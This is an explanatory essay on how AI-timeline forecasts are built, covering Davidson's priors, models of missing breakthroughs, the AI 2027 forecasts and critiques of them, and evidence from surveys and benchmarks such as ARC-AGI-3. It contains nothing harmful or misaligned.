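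He had no way to calculate *F*, so he looked for comparable efforts. Eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved took a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which makes *F* about 300. Notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any year, point to a somewhat higher probability. He considered all these arguments weak, and the choice of comparison is as open to dispute here as it is for cost overruns. He favoured first-trial probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his best guess as 4%, but that is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it.)

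When *v* is 1, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is

$$\frac{m}{F - 1 + n + m}$$

In 2020, after 64 years without success, researchers had a chance of 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, of reaching AGI by 2036. For the ten years from 2026, the same formula gives 2.6%, about a fifth of the figure from Laplace's rule.

Sixty-four years of failure contribute little to this result, since they lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson therefore thought the long history of trying was a weak argument that AGI must be far off. To get down to 1.5% by 2036, a forecaster has to start with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000, which amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

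### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which ten do, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He used percentages because his uncertainty about the required effort spanned several orders of magnitude, and because ideas seem to get harder to find as a field advances.

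He treated 4.3% a year, the long-run growth rate of American research, as normal for a field, and estimated from counts of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11%. A field growing at 11% goes through about two and a half times as many 1% increases each year as one growing at 4.3%. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

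His third definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run to date. The price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude since 1956, and he expected it to fall by two more by 2036. He also considered budgets from $100 million to $100 billion for the largest run in 2036. GPT-3's training run cost $4.6 million in 2020. The $100 million figure now looks far too low. Spending on the leading models grew 2.4-fold a year on average, and at that rate it would have risen from GPT-3's level to more than $100 million in under four years.

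| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The computation figures are higher partly because some versions start counting only when AI systems first used about as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. That happened so recently that there have been few failures to lower the estimate.

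Davidson initially gave each definition a weight of 30% and put 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had made AGI before 2020 likely. This gave him an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is more demanding than doing most valuable work.

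The 8% is a prior from 2021 that deliberately ignores all evidence of progress. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. When Davidson also assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, the probability of AGI by 2036 fell to 4.6%, mainly because less time remained. That assumption has since come true, so 4.6% is now the better starting point. Anyone who thinks recent systems have brought AGI closer should raise it, but the method provides no way to calculate by how much.

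### Objections to the method

The most obvious objection is that the model treats research as a series of identical lottery draws. It makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in any later year, although nobody could have taken all the necessary steps by then. Davidson responded with a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. The calendar-year estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The change is small because this version doesn't specify how many achievements remain, and there may be only one.

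Knowing that several advances are missing would greatly change a forecast. Under Laplace's rule, one advance that researchers have sought without success since 1956 has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If three such advances are needed and they are independent, the chance that all of them arrive by then is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Davidson's main model leaves out the number of missing advances, but he suggested adding uncertainty about it in future work.

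Another objection is that the same formula would give a respectable chance to goals such as turning lead into gold by alchemy. Davidson replied that alchemists had been trying for much longer, that few researchers still work on the problem, and that a forecaster should give more initial weight to its being impossible. This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on sensible inputs, which the formula doesn't supply. Moving the first-trial probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the calendar-year estimate from 8.9% to 1.5%. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a general complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, but the most important assumption here is easy to find and change.

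One academic reviewer doubted that a single probability can express this much ignorance. Before the first toss of a coin, someone who knows it is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a 50% chance. The virtual successes capture part of the difference between them. After ten tails in a row, the first person still says 50%, while the second, following Laplace's rule, says 1 in 12.

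### Counting the missing advances

A forecaster can put the number of missing breakthroughs, which Davidson left out, directly into a model. In a simple version proposed on an internet forum, the forecaster guesses how many breakthroughs remain, how soon the next will come, and whether the gaps between them will grow or shrink. Someone who expects two more breakthroughs, the first within three years, and thinks each later step will be quicker than the last, gets AGI in under nine years. The forecaster gets this firm limit only by treating every guess as certain.

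A version with probabilities shows what happens as the guesses become less certain. Suppose developers spend $10 billion a year, advances arrive at random at an average of one every two years, and AGI follows as soon as the last one arrives. If AGI needs exactly three advances, the chance that it takes more than *t* years is the chance of seeing fewer than three by then:

$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/2}\left(1 + \frac{t}{2} + \frac{(t/2)^2}{2}\right)$$

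The median time to AGI is 5.3 years, and there is a 90% chance of AGI within 10.6 years. At $10 billion a year, 5.3 years of work would cost $53 billion and 10.6 years would cost $106 billion.

Now suppose that the forecaster doesn't know the number and thinks each advance has a one in three chance of being the last one needed. The number then follows a geometric distribution with a mean of three. Advances arrive at a rate of one half per year and a third of them finish the job, so the finishing advance arrives at a rate of one sixth per year:

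$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/6}$$

The median falls to 4.2 years, because there is now a one in three chance that a single advance is enough. The 90th percentile rises to 13.8 years, because AGI might need eight or ten advances. The mean is six years in both cases.

The rate of one sixth was still a guess. Suppose the forecaster is unsure of this overall rate *r*, considers low values more likely than high ones, and gives it the probability density *b*e⁻ᵇʳ. Averaging over all possible rates gives

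$$P(T > t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt} \, b e^{-br} \, dr = \frac{b}{b+t}$$

The median of this distribution is *b*, and its 90th percentile is nine times *b*. Setting *b* to 4.16 years leaves the median unchanged but puts the 90th percentile at about 37 years.

| What the forecaster knows | Median cost | 90th percentile | Mean cost | Chance of taking over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of advances and their rate | $53 billion | $106 billion | $60 billion | Less than 1 in 100 million |
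| Only the rate of advances | $42 billion | $138 billion | $60 billion | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Neither | $42 billion | About $370 billion | Infinite | About 1 in 13 |

### A median without a mean

The mean in the last row is infinite because a delay ten times longer is only about ten times less likely, as in the imaginary project whose cost kept rising tenfold. The long delays come from rates close to zero, which the forecaster considered unlikely but didn't rule out. Ruling out every rate below one in a thousand years would bring the mean down to about 21 years, or $205 billion.

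Although the project's mean cost is infinite, it has an even chance of costing less than $42 billion. A funder who promised to stop after 100 years would spend $134 billion on average and have a 4% chance of not getting AGI. Extending the limit to 1,000 years raises the average to $228 billion. The median stays at $42 billion for any limit beyond the first few years.

Davidson's formula has the same form. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance that AGI takes more than *t* years from 1956 is 299/(299 + *t*), so the mean wait is infinite too. With two virtual successes, the mean would be 599 years, but the chance of AGI by 2036 would rise only from 4.2% to 4.7%. Davidson would have been surprised only by numbers of virtual successes far outside the range from 0.5 to 2. Two forecasters can therefore nearly agree about the next few decades even if only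 one of them has a finite expected date, and data from those decades will hardly help them decide which is right.

Converting the times into dollars requires another assumption, about how much extra money speeds up the advances. The example uses $10 billion a year, but Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on research and development in half a year. If the whole field spends $200 billion a year and advances arrive twenty times as fast, the median cost stays at $42 billion and the median wait falls to about eleven weeks, which is hard to believe. If they arrive no faster, the median wait stays at 4.2 years and the median cost rises to about $830 billion. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, since more money pays for more people to look for an idea but doesn't guarantee that they will find it.

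Growth in spending can also make the expected cost infinite even when the expected time is finite. With an unknown number of advances but a known rate, the mean wait is six years. If spending grew by more than about 18% a year throughout the search without speeding it up, the rare long searches would cost enough to make the mean cost infinite.

### Can anyone measure the inputs?

To estimate the rate of advances from history, a forecaster has to decide what counts as an advance. In one forum discussion, a participant estimated that AI has a major breakthrough about every five years. Another counted seven in about ten years, including skip connections, which let signals bypass layers of a deep network, the transformer design behind today's language models, and the training methods that produced reasoning models. The person who started the discussion called their own estimates "handwavy" and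 hoped someone would attempt a more rigorous analysis.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a lower rate, estimating that breakthroughs large enough to break the existing trend, at least in automating software engineering, happen "more like every 10 years than every couple of years". If AGI needs three advances, the median wait is about 4 years at seven advances per decade, 13 years at two per decade, and 27 years at one per decade.

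These rates partly measure different things. Redwood Research excludes the many useful discoveries that only keep progress on its existing trend, while the participant who counted seven may have included some. Redwood also expects trend-breaking advances to become rarer as the field grows, because a single result matters less when many others arrive alongside it, though it says this may not hold if a few discoveries account for most of the progress. A forum commenter started from the same figure of one per decade but thought that, with more researchers and with AI systems helping them run experiments, the next breakthrough might take four to six years instead of eight to twelve.

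Counts of past discoveries can mislead even when everyone uses the same list. Suppose discoveries arrive after 1, 1.5, 1.83 and 2.08 years, and each adds half as much knowledge as the one before. Someone who counts discoveries will see progress speeding up, although the growth of knowledge is slowing. Eventually the discoveries become so small that people disagree about whether to count them.

The number of advances still needed is even harder to estimate, because there is no record of it. It also has to count advances by the same standard as the rate. Someone who takes a rate of seven per decade from a generous list and a figure of three missing advances from a strict one will get a date that is much too early. If each large advance equals seven small ones, three large advances at one per decade become 21 small ones at seven per decade. The median wait barely changes, from 27 years to 30,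 but the 90th percentile falls from 53 years to 39, because long and short gaps between the 21 small advances tend to cancel out. Dividing the missing work into smaller pieces therefore makes the forecast look more certain, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about that work.

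## How do forecasts allow for obstacles nobody has named?

A list of missing advances can include only those that someone has thought of, so most forecasters make some allowance for the rest. They may define steps broadly enough to cover unnamed obstacles, add months to a schedule, require more capability than the task seems to need, or widen the range of their final estimate.

### Multiplying probabilities

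Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, break the route to AGI into ten steps. They set a stricter target than most forecasters, because by 2043 AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
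| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Get the running cost below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Expand the production of chips and power massively | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delays caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

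Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities of ten steps and get 0.4%. They admit that nobody knows how to do the first step, inventing the algorithms, so the 60% they give it has to cover every obstacle, named or not. Running cost lowers the result more than missing ideas do. The product would rise to 1.7% if the first two steps were certain, and to 2.5% if the running cost were certain instead. Their running-cost estimate assumes the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. Even if all five technical steps were certain, the other five would limit the product to 38%.

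One paper that multiplies ten probabilities concedes that doing so is "almost fated to produce low odds". To get an even chance overall, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the misuse of forecasts that multiply together the probabilities of each required step. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post by jefftk (2016), explains that Yudkowsky thinks people estimating a later step don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have succeeded, and that they overlook other routes to the same result. People also tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they are asked about, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

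Correlation between steps can greatly change the chance that all of them succeed. If ten steps are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.1%. If the first step has a 50% chance but each success makes the next step 80% likely, the chance is 6.7%, nearly 70 times as high.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did allow for this. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, would be much lower if they had not assumed that AGI was on its way. They also say their steps are general enough to cover most routes to AGI. The first reply is convincing for chips but less so for depressions. They assume that one depression occurs every 200 years and that half would delay AGI past 2043. One critic pointed out that severe depressions might be much rarer if AI were already automating a good deal of work.

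Another critic objected that a war or a slow training method would delay AGI rather than prevent it, so a forecaster should add up the delays. Suppose a project has five tasks done one after another, each independently as likely to run a given amount over four years as under. The chance that every task finishes within four years is 1 in 32, but the chance that the whole project finishes within 20 years is 1 in 2, because quick tasks can make up for slow ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that a war counts in their estimate only if it delays AGI past 2043. That partly answers the objection, but they would still need to know how much time the other steps had to spare.

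The ten steps also leave no room for an obstacle outside them. Adding an "other" category to each step can overcorrect. When jefftk estimated his chance of being frozen after death and later revived, his first version had so many of these categories that unlisted problems alone had a 75% chance of preventing it. A modest-sounding 13% chance of an unlisted failure at each of ten steps would have the same effect.

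### Adding months to a schedule

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research in 2027. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It needn't be able to choose research projects or do other kinds of work, so it could arrive well before AGI.

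Their "benchmarks and gaps" model starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people typically spend up to eight hours. It then adds the time needed to cross the gaps between the benchmark and real work. The forecasting firm FutureSearch supplied its own estimates. These are the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
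|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The last row is an explicit allowance for unknown unknowns. It makes up about 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. These shares are rough because medians don't add up exactly.

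Lifland gave his estimate of 5.5 months an 80% range of 1 to 30 months. Under the model's lognormal distribution, this implies only a 1% chance that unnamed obstacles will take more than ten years of progress at the 2024 rate. The row therefore allows for forgotten engineering problems but hardly at all for a missing conceptual advance that takes decades. The model handles correlation between the gaps better than a simple sum would, because a simulation that draws one long gap is more likely to draw others.

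The blogger titotal found in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the simulation never uses the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to RE-Bench scores. The curve predicts that AI will match the best people in 2026, but the forecasters entered their own date ranges instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters listed these ranges, as titotal later acknowledged, but readers could easily have thought the ranges came from the curve.

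According to titotal, the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, "so there's no good way to validate them". Adding adjustable numbers also makes it easier to get almost any answer. In one demonstration, titotal fitted two curves to the same 11 measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one curve reached tasks of infinite length and the other reached tasks lasting a few months.

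Lifland accepted several of the corrections, and the AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for them. He also agreed that the number of adjustable inputs is a reason to distrust the forecast. But he defended using judgement where there were no data, because the alternative was to leave out factors he thought highly relevant. I think he has the better argument on unnamed obstacles, because deleting their row is the same as estimating that they add zero months. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also says that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

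*Comments on AI 2027* discusses a more damaging objection to the row, which is that people have poor intuitions about which abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI, but concedes that people once thought chess required general intelligence. A forecaster could base the size of the allowance on how much earlier lists left out.

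### Demanding more capability

Lifland and Jurkovic also built a simpler model without a list of gaps. It uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model extends the trend until AI can complete tasks of a chosen length. Forecasters can choose a greater length to allow for whatever the tests leave out.

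Jurkovic required 1.5 months. Lifland thought real coding work required about six months but raised this to ten years on METR's tests, a twentyfold margin. How much time such a margin adds depends on the shape of the trend. The model starts with tasks of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Before any adjustment for cost or for AI speeding up research, that gives:

| Required task length | Wait if the doubling time stays constant | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
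|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months |

With a constant doubling time, raising the requirement from ten years to a thousand adds 30 months. With the accelerating trend it adds only four, because the waits between doublings form a series with a finite sum:

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

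As titotal pointed out, the accelerating curve reaches infinity at the same point in time whatever the starting task length or the length required. Requiring longer tasks as a precaution may therefore add almost no time to a forecast. Lifland gave an accelerating trend a 45% chance, and Jurkovic gave it 40%.

The group's later AI Futures Model forecasts when AI companies will have an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

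Kokotajlo had also cut the required task length from three years to one. At the group's estimated doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, that change alone would bring the date forward by six or seven months. The rest of the 18-month shift must come from other changes, including a newer version of METR's measurements. The two medians alone don't show how much of the shift reflects faster progress and how much a smaller margin.

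By August the group had become less satisfied with task length as a measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite task length would correspond to an automated coder. They added forecasts from AI companies' revenue and, with more weight, from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In a simple version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially:

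$$\text{months to wait} = D \times \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{required}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

*D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The current uplift matters more, since lowering it to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would lengthen the wait to 44 months.

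Requiring a high uplift allows for unnamed obstacles only if the trend continues until AI overcomes them. If engineers still had to do a tenth of the original work at the old speed, uplift could never exceed 10, however fast AI did the rest. The full model allows for a long tail of such work, but the length of that tail is also an estimate.

### Widening the range and mixing models

Forecasters can also adjust a model's result without changing the model. In 2025, Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model gave a median of 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his overall forecast was 2030. For FutureSearch, the model gave 2032 and the overall forecast was 2033. FutureSearch's article *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that both overall forecasts include a significant probability that some other factor will greatly slow progress.

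Jurkovic's median moved from 2027 to 2028, but the top of his 80% range fell from 2044 to 2040. Allowing for unknown obstacles would normally make the top of the range later. However, his overall forecast also included the simpler model, whose range ended in 2033, and this may have outweighed the extra caution.

In the August update, Brendan Halstead made an adjustment that is easier to examine. His model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of unknown unknowns. One way to get the same result is to assume a one in five chance that the model is badly wrong, and that in this case the probabilities are 20% and 40%:

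$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.60$$

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.80$$

Halstead didn't present it this way, and other combinations would also work. But splitting the adjustment into a chance of error and a forecast for that case lets people argue about each part, whereas a flat reduction of ten percentage points gives them much less to examine.

Cotra and Davidson each similarly reserve 10% for the possibility that AGI is out of reach. This prevents overconfidence about the distant future, but it barely affects the median. It also doesn't help forecasters account for an obstacle that would delay AGI by 15 years.

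Mixing several models gives some protection if they are likely to fail for different reasons. The August forecasts combine task length, uplift and revenue, with weights that each forecaster chooses. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and all three rely on the same model of AI progress to produce a date. If that model leaves out a necessary step, all three dates will be too early. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen ones that confirmed their existing views.

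All the August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. An unexpected law or a voluntary pause could therefore delay the automated coder without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

### Unknown shortcuts

Most of these allowances make the forecast later, but an unknown unknown can also be a shortcut. The "anything else" row in the gaps table can't be negative, so it can't represent an idea that makes several other rows unnecessary. When a forecast multiplies probabilities, an unlisted route makes the true chance of success higher than the product, the opposite of an unlisted obstacle's effect.

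One reason to lean towards delay is that a shortcut can save at most four years on a project expected to take four, while an obstacle could add forty. Suppose the project is equally likely to take half as long as expected, exactly as long, or twice as long. The mean rises from four years to 4.7, but the median is still four. To move the median later, a forecaster therefore needs evidence that obstacles are more likely than shortcuts or proportionally larger.

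Planners of weapons and chemical plants nearly always left out more costs than savings, which is a reason to raise estimates that add up the parts of a plan. That record is less relevant to forecasts that extend a trend. METR's measurements already reflect the obstacles that slowed AI developers in the past and the shortcuts that helped them, so extending the trend assumes that both will continue at about the same rate. A forecaster who adds an extra delay therefore needs a reason to think that the remaining obstacles are worse. Cotra's largest known error pushed her forecast later, because algorithms improved much faster than she expected.

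Lifland still moves his median later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, plausibly because a simplified model leaves out steps that take time. Until recently, for example, the AI Futures Model ignored the time needed to retrain AI systems with newly discovered algorithms. But it also leaves out AI's contribution to designing and producing hardware, which could speed up progress. Lifland corrects for that separately when he forecasts what happens after the automated coder arrives.

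Listing many possible routes to AGI can make it look too likely, much as listing many required steps can make it look too unlikely. The title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests this problem. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. But if they all depend on the same missing idea, they may succeed or fail together, in which case the chance is only 10%.

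### Have these methods been right before?

There is very little evidence on whether multiplying the probabilities of separate steps gives good forecasts. Yudkowsky's main example against the method is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump an even chance at each of six stages, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. This result counts against the method, but it is only one forecast.

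In the method's defence, jefftk says that companies routinely use it to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and that it works fairly well. Those companies can measure each step with thousands of visitors, but nobody can measure how often a civilisation invents the algorithms for AGI. He asked readers for more cases, successful or not, because two examples of failure weren't enough to judge the method. One of those examples was his own estimate about being frozen and revived, which has no outcome yet.

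Sanders has a good record in forecasting contests, including a top prize in a science and technology tournament. But he has said that most of the tournament's comparable questions covered months to years, and he wouldn't put much weight on it.

Lifland comes closest to checking an allowance for unknown unknowns. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad to have moved his 2025 forecast from the model's December 2028 to 2030, because the later date now looked more accurate. But neither date has arrived, so he was comparing an old forecast with newer ones. The same update estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, before both dates, though this milestone is somewhat easier than the superhuman coder he forecast in 2025.

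Shorter-term forecasts could provide a better test. Before a new benchmark comes out, forecasters could list the abilities AI needs to reach a given score, estimate the time for each, and add a separate allowance for anything they missed. After AI reached the score, they could compare the allowance with the error in their estimates. Repeating this on dozens of benchmarks would show whether unnamed obstacles usually outweigh unnamed shortcuts, at least for goals that take a year or two.

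## Do researchers think new ideas are still needed, and what would that cost?

Researchers disagree about whether AGI requires a new idea. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

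These results don't show that researchers changed their minds between the two surveys. Someone who expects current methods to lead to AGI through steady, small improvements could have doubted in 2025 that scaling would be enough and denied in 2026 that AGI needs a breakthrough.

### If known methods are enough

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, stated this view bluntly around the end of 2024. According to Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long*, he thought the better question was now "how much until AGI?", because anyone who could afford enough computing power could already build it. He admitted that this might mean buying all the computing power in the world.

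He didn't say how much computing power would be enough, so a purchase that falls short can't prove him wrong, though it can raise the minimum amount that might be enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that pace has continued, the largest training runs now use about 20 times as much computation as they did when he spoke. In the Cybernews poll, only 22.3% of researchers thought AGI already existed.

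Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a more detailed case in November 2026. He wrote that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). A company can buy all of these. Wang reasons that the hardest problems in a leading American school mathematics contest demand more intelligence than most office work, so a model that solves them but fails in an office must lack something else. However, problems that are harder for people aren't necessarily harder for machines, as chess showed. A contest problem fits on one page and has a definite answer, while an office worker has to learn over months what colleagues want.

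The record of recent forecasts gives this side better support. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on large datasets, learning by trial and error, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that all four have kept working and that his own figures for the end of 2026 were too low. Forecasters with excellent records on geopolitical questions underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. This is good evidence that known methods were still producing progress by October 2026, but many people who think a new idea is needed would agree with that.

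### What might be missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He left Meta to build "world models" at his startup AMI. These systems learn to predict how their surroundings will change and what their actions will do.

LeCun supports this with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported in late November. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes by his reckoning. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

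$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \text{ MB} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

A small child has seen about as much data as the largest models are trained on. LeCun concludes from this that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation is a weak basis for that conclusion because it measures how much storage the data would need rather than how much information it contains, and most of what the eye sees in one second repeats what it saw the second before. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data, yet they develop normal human intelligence. Developers also train leading models on images and through trial and error, so a limit on what models can learn from text alone wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

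Learning on the job is a more serious gap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems might become very good at improving benchmark scores without finding the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. They mention algorithms that learn from few examples and keep adjusting the model's parameters while people use it. Researchers usually call the second ability continual learning. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, after which the model relies on whatever text and notes are in its input.

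Continual learning may not need a conceptual advance. A company could give its models longer notes, or retrain them every night on the previous day's work. If either method worked at an affordable price, continual learning would be an engineering problem. A new idea would be needed if the notes became unusable after a few months and retraining made the model forget its older skills. Researchers can test both methods, so continual learning is a better candidate for a missing idea than a general lack of "understanding".

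### What closed earlier gaps?

Programs can now do several things that once seemed to need new ideas. For example, McCarthy had complained that programs could not play Go well. AlphaGo's developers later achieved strong play by combining existing methods in a new way, using neural networks, trial-and-error learning and a search through possible moves.

McCarthy also doubted that bigger neural networks would be enough, but large language models now have much of the common sense that Lenat's team tried to write down by hand. This required both scale and the transformer design, which Google researchers published in 2017.

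AI performance on competition mathematics improved quickly after developers trained "reasoning" models to work through long chains of steps before answering. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) call these models a notable algorithmic improvement and a paradigm shift in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The trial-and-error training method behind them was decades old, but developers had to find out how to make it work on language models.

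So the sceptics were partly right, because each case involved new ideas as well as computing power. But ordinary research produced those ideas within years, and most of them adapted existing work. The three cases also suffer from survivorship bias, because they leave out gaps that are still open.

In the most recent case, on November 21, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude's help. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians were still examining the proof when Raj wrote about it two days after the announcement.

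IT之家 links LeCun's view to a paper in which Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't replace human genius because they lack its creative leaps. If the proof holds up, that claim will be much harder to defend. But VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so it is hard to tell how much of the leap the machine made.

### The ARC-AGI-3 case

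ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. It tests the ability to learn something new from little experience, which many sceptics say current systems lack. People can solve every game, but the best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both used the standard harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

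Any forecast in March that these games needed an idea that would take decades to find was wrong. The rise to 62.7% could have come from a new idea, more computation or practice on similar games, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. But both of Astra's scores came from the same model, so a better model can't explain the difference between them. Better management of its working notes closed nearly all of the remaining gap on this test.

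According to Voss, ARC-AGI creator François Chollet argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. The companies he was criticising went from scoring almost nothing to scoring more than half the points on his newest test in under six months, which is awkward for his argument.

The games still leave out much of what a job requires. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and none takes months. A model could solve them all and still be unable to remember in June what a client told it in January. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

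### How much came from algorithms and how much from scale?

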